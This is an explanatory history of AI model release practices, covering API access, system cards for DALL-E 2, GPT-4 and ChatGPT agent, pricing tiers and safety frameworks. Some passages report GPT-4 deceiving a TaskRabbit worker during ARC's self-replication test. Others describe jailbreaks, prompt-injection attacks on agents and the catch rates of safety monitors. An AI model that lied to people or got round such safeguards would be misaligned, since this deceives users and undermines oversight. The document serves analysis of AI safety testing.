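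Shevlane considers withholding part of the information a poor substitute, because people then know either too little to use a technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The chatbot could not reply without that code, but users who found a replacement online got its full output, including the offensive text. Shevlane also classes GPT-2's staged release as this kind of selective disclosure, since the smaller models were worse at harmless tasks too and anyone could modify them.

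Some researchers have tried to protect models that run on the user's own computer. One method, MimosaNet, adds weights that leave performance unchanged until somebody alters them, and then the model stops working properly. Another makes the model perform well only with a secret key. Shevlane thinks such protection is hard to achieve and prefers hosting models remotely.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and later moved to Hugging Face, places releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Greater openness makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control. An API falls between the extremes, because outsiders can study the model's behaviour while the developer monitors their use. Solaiman cautions that approved users may still give other people access by sharing their passwords or screens.

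Her review of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies kept most of their powerful ones closed. OpenAI chose restricted access more often than any other company. Google and DeepMind most often released nothing, so the GPT-3 API was fairly open by comparison.

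### Power and outside research

Structured access gives the developer a lot of power. OpenAI decided which businesses could launch, which countries could sign up and whether Rohrer's chatbots could continue, while also selling the service. Solaiman adds that people all over the world use AI systems, but large AI companies are concentrated in Western countries and rarely employ the people their systems affect most.

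Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubts that publishing a model distributes power. People who download it can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. If everyone has unrestricted access, a community cannot enforce any rules it agrees on. The benefits may also go to those who are already powerful. Shevlane points out that an employer can use AI to monitor staff, but staff can hardly use it to monitor their employer.

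This is a good answer to the claim that open release is democratic in itself. It is less useful to someone in Rohrer's position, who wanted to keep his project running and had no need to govern anyone else's. There were also no outside rules for access when OpenAI made its decisions. Four years later, Toh and Jain (2026) were still arguing in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should define access tiers. They accept that developers can assign tiers quickly, but object that no independent body checks the result.

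Researchers also complained that the original GPT-3 API let them query the model but not examine it. OpenAI's academic access programme had tens of thousands of applicants in September 2020 and was admitting very few. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so OpenAI was choosing which questions about its own model researchers could pursue first.

Shevlane suggested that researchers could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results without revealing the weights. Trusted researchers could receive deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone copy the model. He also proposed a central platform that would host models for many developers, including university laboratories that cannot afford their own service, with expert staff deciding who could use which models. These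 ideas would answer much of the complaint, but they were proposals, and Shevlane did not know how much researchers could examine before they learned enough to rebuild a model.

### The joint statement of June 2022

By 2022 OpenAI had competitors with the same problems. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had introduced its Jurassic-1 Jumbo model in the summer of 2021, and Cohere also sold access to language models. On 2 June 2022 the three companies published joint recommendations, *Best practices for deploying language models*, based on their experience with APIs. They hoped the recommendations would also be useful to developers who published their models' weights.

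The companies recommended that providers publish rules against misuse and enforce them, for example with rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. They said providers should test their models, reduce harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code. They also advised providers to consult widely, publish lessons about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs with respect.

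A year before the joint statement, Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic had urged the leading developers to set guidelines that others could follow, according to Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022). Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied comments supporting the statement. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, praised it as a first step but wanted academics, civil society and government to help write more detailed rules.

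The recommendations were voluntary, and each provider was left to judge for itself whether it had followed them. The three companies called them preliminary and expected them to change significantly. Less than five months later, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval.

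## 2022 to 2023: system cards for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

The joint statement of June 2022 recommended that providers document their models' weaknesses. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published such a document for its image generator DALL-E 2, covering both the model and the safeguards around it. These documents are now called system cards, a term Meta introduced for its social media products.

On 23 February 2022 Meta published a prototype system card for the Instagram feed. It explained how Instagram ranks unseen posts from accounts a person follows by how likely they are to interest that person. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that model cards give an incomplete picture because a model is often one part of a larger system. For example, one system may use an image classifier to flag harmful content and another may use it to recommend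 posts, so a card for the classifier alone would leave out much of its effect on users.

Meta wanted the cards to make sense to ordinary users as well as experts. It acknowledged that a card can go out of date as the system changes, that simplifying a technical explanation can make it wrong, and that too much detail could help attackers. In June 2023 the company announced 22 system cards for ranking on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI also wrote about whole systems, but concentrated on the risks of a new model and the steps it had taken before release.

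### Why DALL-E 2 needed more than a model card

In April 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, with a document called "Risks and Limitations", stored on GitHub as `system-card.md`. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, links to that file. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) called the same document a model card, so people were already using both terms for the same thing.

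The pictures a customer could get from DALL-E 2 depended on OpenAI's rules and filters as well as the model's weights. The rules banned violent, adult and political images, among others. Filters checked the text of each request and any picture the user uploaded, and the system produced no image if either seemed to break the rules. OpenAI said on the product's website that automated systems and human reviewers also looked for misuse.

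OpenAI's work on bias shows why it matters whether a document covers the model or the system. OpenAI filtered sexual content out of the training data, partly to protect women from harm, but found that the filtered model drew women less often and, for one prompt, drew almost only men. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filtering classifiers might also be biased. Either problem would make the filter remove more pictures of women than of men.

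In July 2022 OpenAI added a system-level correction for bias to DALL-E 2, which applied when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Tests of the model alone would still have shown the bias, because the correction was applied outside the model.

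The DALL-E 2 system card included sample pictures of lawyers and flight attendants that showed gender and racial bias. In it, OpenAI warned that people could use DALL-E 2 images to deceive others and that such images could affect how people judge the authenticity of content in general, according to BigDATAwire (2022). Vice also reported the card's warnings about harassment and doctored pictures of news events. OpenAI listed the launch itself as a risk, since demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it.

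### From 400 users to 1.5 million

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, which is called red teaming. One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI agreed. About 400 people had access at first, and none could use the images commercially. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* lists them as 200 OpenAI employees, a few researchers, ten creatives and 165 "company friends", including board members. A group with so many insiders was unlikely to show how hostile strangers would use the system.

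On 18 May OpenAI announced that it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images by then. OpenAI's systems or its users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts responsible. That comes to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, although OpenAI had asked these early users not to share realistic images containing faces.

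A paid beta followed in July and brought in more than a million users. In September OpenAI dropped the waiting list, and by then over 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI (2022). OpenAI did not update the card when it dropped the waiting list. The last change to the card's GitHub repository was on 20 July 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects.

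Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a limited release reveals problems a developer cannot predict. He also said that some of the company's researchers wanted to release DALL-E 2 because competitors were catching up. Vox questioned whether learning more justified a launch when OpenAI already knew about many of the problems. The bias correction gives Brundage's argument some support, because OpenAI introduced it after watching people use the preview for three months, although the company already knew about the bias in April.

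### GPT-4's testers and what they found

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, together with the *GPT-4 System Card*. The card cites model cards, Meta's system cards and the DALL-E 2 document as inspiration. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. The card covers text only and leaves out custom fine-tuning and image input, which GPT-4 could also accept.

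More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI examine the model, and OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name in the card. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. They tried early versions and then versions with some safeguards added, and their findings guided further testing. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its selection of experts favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. It also said that taking part did not mean endorsing the release.

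OpenAI grouped the risks under twelve headings:

| Risk area | A finding or concern from the card |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world |
| Harmful content | An early version gave advice on self-harm and on planning attacks |
| Bias and unequal service | Some versions hedged on whether women should be allowed to vote |
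| Disinformation | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor |
| Weapons | It shortened some research by several hours, but its answers were often vague or wrong |
| Privacy | It could link a university email address to a phone number |
| Cybersecurity | It explained some software flaws but was poor at building attacks that used them |
| Risky emergent behaviour | It failed at copying itself and gathering resources |
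| Interaction with other systems | With added tools, it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug |
| Economic effects | It could displace workers, including in skilled fields such as law |
| Acceleration of AI development | Forecasters expected a further six-month delay to reduce this risk |
| Overreliance | Its cautious wording may lead users to trust it too much |

The evidence behind these entries varies widely. For weapons, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and compared how long the research took, but they did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to build a weapon. The economic section relies mostly on other people's research and OpenAI's expectations.

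For the chemistry test, a tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. The tester started with a harmless drug, but OpenAI warned that the same steps could be used to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The tester then tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or had trusted the tester's university connection.

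### The early version and the released version

The card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with minimal safeguards. GPT-4-launch had further training to make it helpful and harmless. OpenAI often used the early version to describe risks because it better showed what the model could do without safeguards.

OpenAI trained the released version of GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training rewards the kinds they prefer. After this training, the model still answered some requests it should have refused and refused others it should have answered. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward, in which a copy of GPT-4 used a written set of rules to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, banned content or a safe reply. Training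 then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

In one example, a user asked for websites selling unlicensed guns. GPT-4-early named some, and GPT-4-launch refused. In another, a user asked for an antisemitic statement that would get past Twitter's moderators. GPT-4-early suggested euphemisms. GPT-4-launch also failed, writing that it felt "strong disagreement and dislike" towards followers of Judaism. OpenAI cautioned that it had picked its examples to illustrate particular problems.

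Most of the card's figures compare GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for banned content, and it followed the company's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures support OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5, but they don't measure how much the final safeguards improved on GPT-4-early. For that comparison, the card relies largely on examples.

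### The Alignment Research Center's test

OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4. ARC, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, wanted to know whether the model could keep itself running and make copies of itself without human help. Its researchers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and give tasks to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

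ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks, including running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding GPT-4's traces on its current server. In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

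ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it. In the CAPTCHA exchange, the model deceived a person as one step in a task, but this does not show that GPT-4 could plan and complete the whole sequence. The card gives no success rates for the individual tasks.

A larger weakness of the result is that ARC could not fine-tune the model for these tasks and never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that version's abilities, but released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments.

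### Risks that remained

OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and "brittle in some cases". Users could still get past them with prompts called jailbreaks. One of the most effective methods used the system message, the instructions a developer uses to set up a chatbot. In OpenAI's example, a system message told GPT-4 to adopt, for academic purposes, the views of an incel, a member of a misogynist online subculture, and the model did so.

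OpenAI had designed and tested most of the safeguards in English and from an American point of view, so it expected them to make mistakes in other languages and cultural contexts. A later revision of the card also says that GPT-4 sometimes generated images when requests it refused in English were written in Morse code. Shane Jones, a software engineer, had found and publicly reported the problem.

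OpenAI also noted that fine-tuning had not removed the pre-trained model's latent ability to produce harmful content, so the company combined the refusals with monitoring, warnings and bans.

### What OpenAI kept secret

The card runs to dozens of pages on risks, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with it, contains almost nothing about how the company built the model. It omits GPT-4's size, although OpenAI had published the number of parameters in GPT-3. It also omits the architecture, hardware, computing power, training method and how OpenAI assembled the data. A graph of performance against computing power sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, so readers cannot work out the actual amount. This secrecy became the main criticism of the release.

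OpenAI cited competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding technical details. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. It did not explain which details were dangerous and which were only commercially valuable. The safety argument is more convincing for the training method, which could help others build a similar model, than for a general description of the data.

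The missing information affects how far outsiders can trust the results. A model may score well on a test because it saw the questions during training. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. It checked the other tests for the same problem, but outsiders could not repeat those checks without the training data. The original model card proposal had asked developers to give at least some account of their training data.

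### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include:

- the safety evaluations the company had carried out, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them
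- limitations that affect which uses are appropriate
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing

The GPT-4 card already covered all of these subjects. The reporting promise did not require companies to disclose a model's size, training data or computing power, so OpenAI could keep those details secret and still comply.

The words "within scope" also narrowed the promise. The commitments on particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release a new model without having to publish a report. The commitments set no deadline or common format for the reports and no penalty for failing to publish one. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia,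 Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

Anthropic had published *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* with Claude 2 on 11 July, ten days before the White House announcement. The model card reported tests for bias, truthfulness and harmful answers. Google had released a technical report on its PaLM 2 models in May, in which it also withheld details of their size and architecture. On 6 December it published a report on Gemini, its next family of models, with a model card in an appendix. The report included results for Gemini Ultra, the most capable model in the family, which Google did not offer to the public until February 2024.

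## 2023 to 2026: model tiers, usage tiers and packaged services

Google announced its first Gemini family in December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general work and Nano for phones. Anthropic similarly divided its Claude 3 models into Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in March 2024. OpenAI had sold GPT-3 in four sizes in 2020. By 2026 all three developers were selling a range of models and charging separately for speed, tools and computing time.

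Prices differ widely within a model family. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus. Haiku cost a sixtieth as much, at $0.25 and $1.25. Sonnet cost $3 and $15, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*.

The table gives the main models' prices in late November 2026. The sources are Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and, for Google, a roundup by TecAdmin (2026). Luna's price comes from Riley's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6* (2026).

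| Developer | Model | Main use | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning and very long tasks | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Long coding and office tasks | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A balance of speed and ability | $2 | $10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sorting and extraction in bulk | $0.10 | $0.50 |
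| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest coding and research | $8 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday coding and agent work | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | Summaries and extraction in bulk | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | The most difficult reasoning | $2 ($4 from 1 December) | $10 ($20 from 1 December) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Long-running agents | $3 | $15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Fast everyday work | $1.50 | $7.50 |

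Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens. A model's name in an app may differ from its name in the API. For example, OpenAI called Astra "GPT-6 Pro" and Sol "GPT-6" in ChatGPT's price list.

### How developers make smaller models, and why they sell them

A smaller model costs less to run because the hardware does less arithmetic for each token. The simplest way to make one is to train a network with fewer weights, but a developer can also distil one from its own larger model. In ordinary training, a model learns from the one word that came next in a text. In distillation, it can also learn from the probabilities the larger model gave all the other words, so each example carries more information. Google distilled its first Nano models from larger Gemini models and stored their weights in a compressed form to save memory.

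A large model can also be fairly cheap to run if it uses only part of its network at a time. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 71 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Riley reports that OpenAI trained Sol and Luna in much the same way as Astra and then tuned them for cost, but it is unclear how much of the saving comes from smaller networks.

Selling a range of models is profitable because customers' tasks differ so much in difficulty and value. A company that sorts a million support tickets a month needs a low price, while a company moving an old program to a new language may pay more for fewer mistakes. Anthropic advises customers to choose Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most products and Opus for the most complex reasoning. Cheap models can also bring in useful data. Google offers Hydrogen free through its API, within limits, and uses the data from free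 customers to improve its products.

The cheaper models compete with the expensive ones. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. A customer that found similar results on its own code would have little reason to buy Astra, but a developer that sold only its best model would lose that customer to a competitor. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5, and minutes later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of their predecessors.

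### The price of one request

A customer who sends a 20,000-token contract to Claude Fable 5.2 and receives a 2,000-token summary pays 16 cents for the input, at $8 per million tokens, and 8 cents for the output, at $40 per million, for a total of 24 cents. The same request on Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 6 cents, with 4 cents for the input and 2 cents for the output. OpenAI's Astra and Sol have the same prices as these two models.

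Both companies halve the price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later:

| Model | Standard price of the request | Batch price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.24 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.06 | $0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.003 | $0.0015 |

The bill for 10,000 contracts would be $2,400 on a top model at the standard price and $300 on a middle model in a batch. Customers can also pay more for faster responses. OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens for Astra in a batch, $8 at the standard speed, $16 in Fast mode and $24 in Ultrafast mode. The Ultrafast price will rise to $48 from March 2027.

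Anthropic charges much less for repeated material. If 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens are a rulebook that the customer sends with every request, Anthropic can store the processed text and reuse it, a feature it calls prompt caching. Storing the rulebook for five minutes costs 18 cents. Each later request within that time costs about 10 cents instead of 24, and most of that 10 cents is for the output.

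The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, and providers also charge for the reasoning a model writes before answering. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test of professional work, with 22% fewer output tokens. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%, so the output for that test would cost about 38% less.

### Spending, account age and limits

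The usage tier limits how many such requests a customer can send. On OpenAI's Build tier, Astra's limit is 5,000 requests or a million tokens a minute. At 20,000 tokens per contract, the customer can send only about 50 contracts a minute. Each contract costs 24 cents, so at that rate the customer would reach the tier's monthly spending ceiling of $500 after 2,083 contracts, in 42 minutes. On the Grow tier, the customer could send 2,000 a minute and would reach the ceiling of $200,000 in about seven hours.

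OpenAI and Anthropic both once required customers to wait as well as pay to reach higher usage tiers. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, reproduces an older scheme with five paid tiers. Customers reached the second tier once they had paid $50 and at least 7 days had passed since their first payment. The fifth required $1,000 and 30 days. Anthropic had four tiers, with deposits of $5 to $400 and waits of up to 14 days.

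Anthropic had dropped the waiting periods by October 2025, and OpenAI by September 2026. A waiting period is a weak form of vetting, because someone with a new account and a stolen card cannot send much traffic before the provider or the card's owner notices. Anthropic may still consider an account's age when it assigns tiers. Its customers can request higher limits once they use half of their current ones, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*.

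A high limit does not guarantee capacity. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, and OpenAI can reject requests when a model is overloaded or when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Businesses that need dependable capacity can pay OpenAI to reserve it.

### Dated versions and retirement

Customers name a model in each request, and many of these names contain a date. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 29 September 2025. A customer can test a dated version and keep using it after newer ones come out. With an alias such as `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest`, OpenAI switches customers to a newer model when one is ready and changes the price to match.

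Providers keep each version only for a limited time because it takes up hardware. Anthropic set 30 November 2026 as the last day for that version of Sonnet 4.5, 14 months after the date in its name. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, o3 and four related models for shutdown on 11 December. Providers can make a more definite promise for a new model. Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, a year after its release.

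When OpenAI shuts down a model, a customer's requests fail until the customer switches to another. TecAdmin reports that Google planned instead to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026. Customers' software would keep working, but the answers would come from a model they may never have tested.

A dated version fixes the model but not the filters around it, so the service may block a request this month that it answered last month. Customers who have fine-tuned a model depend on the provider even more. OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models only until it retires the base model, and it has closed fine-tuning to new users.

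### The same models from cloud companies

Many businesses buy these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where they already have accounts. The cloud company sends the bill but does not always run the service. Amazon runs Claude on its Bedrock platform and sets the price there, and Google does the same for one of its two Claude services. Anthropic runs the other Google service, as well as Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. For the AWS and Foundry services, Anthropic charges in units worth one cent, so the 24-cent request appears on the cloud bill as 24 units. OpenAI also sells models through Bedrock, where prices may differ.

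The company that runs a model matters more for safety than the company that bills the customer, because the operator has to screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. On Azure, Microsoft has long run OpenAI's models behind its own content filters and abuse monitoring, so two customers can use the same weights under different safeguards. A person banned by the developer might also open an account with a reseller, unless the companies share information about abuse.

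### From text to tools and agents

The GPT-3 API returned text, and the customer decided what to do with it. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling, which lets a model request an action. A shop might describe a function called `get_order_status` in its request to the API. When a visitor asks about a parcel, the model returns the name of the function and the order number in a fixed format. The shop's software looks up the order and sends back the result, and the model uses it to write an answer. The model has no direct access to the shop's database, and the shop can refuse to run the function.

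With hosted tools, the provider carries out the action too. For code execution, the model writes a program, runs it in a container (an isolated space on the provider's servers) and reads the output. OpenAI charges 3 cents for a 20-minute session in its smallest container. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month and then charges 5 cents an hour. Both companies charge a cent per web search, plus the price of the text the model reads. An average web page has about 2,500 tokens, so reading one with Fable 5.2 costs another 2 cents.

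Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024. The model receives a screenshot and replies with an instruction, such as where to click. The customer's software carries out the instruction and returns a new screenshot. This lets a model use programs that have no API, but each step takes time and the screenshots count as input.

An agent repeats such steps until it has finished a task. OpenAI's deep research, for example, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work on software. Anthropic also rents out infrastructure for running agents at 8 cents an hour, not counting time the agent spends waiting for the customer. In its example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents, including 50 cents for tokens.

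| Service | What the provider runs | What stays with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model and its filters | Any use of the text |
| Function calling | The model and its filters | The function, and the choice to run it |
| Hosted code execution | Also the container and its network access | The files it supplies |
| Web search | Also the search and the retrieval of pages | The question, and the use of the answer |
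| Computer use through the API | The model and its filters | The computer, and each click on it |
| Deep research | The model, the tools and the whole sequence of steps | The task, and the use of the report |
| Claude Code, or Codex on the user's computer | The model and its filters | The files, the commands and the permissions |

A provider that hosts the tools can block access to a website or disconnect a container from the internet. Anthropic has less control over Claude Code, which runs commands on the user's own machine. It can stop responding to requests, but it cannot undo a command that has deleted a file.

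### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined the research skills of deep research with the ability of Operator, an earlier agent, to use websites through a remote browser. OpenAI added a terminal for running code and connectors to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. The model belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

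In most tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the new model did about as well as o3 or better. The combination of tools created risks that such tests do not measure. One was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an attacker might add text to a web page instructing the agent to open the user's email and copy a message into a form. ChatGPT agent could read the page, open the email and send the data, while a chatbot without tools could do little with such an instruction.

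OpenAI trained the model to ignore these instructions and tested it without the product's other protections. It ignored 99.5% of artificial attacks in a text browser and 95% of the attacks that testers had devised in the visual browser. It resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data, which are among the most damaging. The older version of Operator based on o3, which had access to fewer tools, resisted 75%.

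To compensate, OpenAI used automated monitors to look for attacks, limited the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets, and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract its contents. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent paused if the user stopped watching.

The agent could also make an expensive mistake without any attacker, such as buying the wrong product. OpenAI trained it to ask the user before taking actions with outside effects. It asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every test that involved completing a financial transaction. The agent refused 89% of requests for high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while the o3 version of Operator had refused 98%.

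ChatGPT agent needed a separate card largely because a card for o3 alone could not have covered the browser, the terminal or the confirmations. The tools also affected what the product could do in biology. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said ChatGPT agent was the first model the company had classified this way.

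OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. It argued that earlier models had already come close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards despite the lack of proof.

The clearest sign of improvement came from SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, which gave the agent ten difficult questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions from another test, the agent did no better than o3. Both samples were very small, but the results suggest that the agent's advantage came more from finding and combining sources than from knowing more biology.

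Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a less experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI also tested whether an early version of ChatGPT agent, with safeguards, helped beginners answer questions about producing anthrax or the poison abrin. Participants used either ordinary resources such as search engines or those resources plus the agent. Average scores on abrin were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax they were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. The study also provides little evidence about what a beginner could do after defeating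 the safeguards.

Testing a hosted product brought its own problems. An agent that can browse may find the answers to a published test online. The product can also change during the evaluation. This happened during SecureBio's work, when the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and its scores on two tests fell below o3's.

Because of the High rating, OpenAI added two monitors to the model. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether each response was safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the monitor would miss less dangerous content. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many dangerous questions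 on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities before launch.

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the rating a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the card, objects that OpenAI did not say clearly whether its security against theft of the weights met its own High standard. The review also criticises the card for not discussing misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Misalignment was relevant because the product could act on websites by itself.

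In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 as a family of models with a single system card. The *GPT-5 System Card* cites the treatment of ChatGPT agent and applies the same precautionary High rating in biology to gpt-5-thinking, the family's reasoning model.

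## 2023 to 2026: system cards tied to capability thresholds

In the GPT-4 card of March 2023, OpenAI covered twelve kinds of risk but did not state what test result would have stopped the release. Six months later Anthropic published a policy that tied its releases to test results, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. All three companies then began recording in their cards how they had applied these policies. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, had a section on the release decision process.

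### Three policies with the same logic

Each company names a few capabilities that could lead to mass harm, tests new models for them, and sets the safeguards required for any model that has one.

| Policy | First published | Dangerous capabilities | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | September 2023 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Anthropic applies the safeguards it has planned for that threshold |
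| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | December 2023 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" models need safeguards before release, "Critical" ones already during development |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | May 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Release needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

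OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent in 2025 and its first Critical rating, for cyber capability, to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

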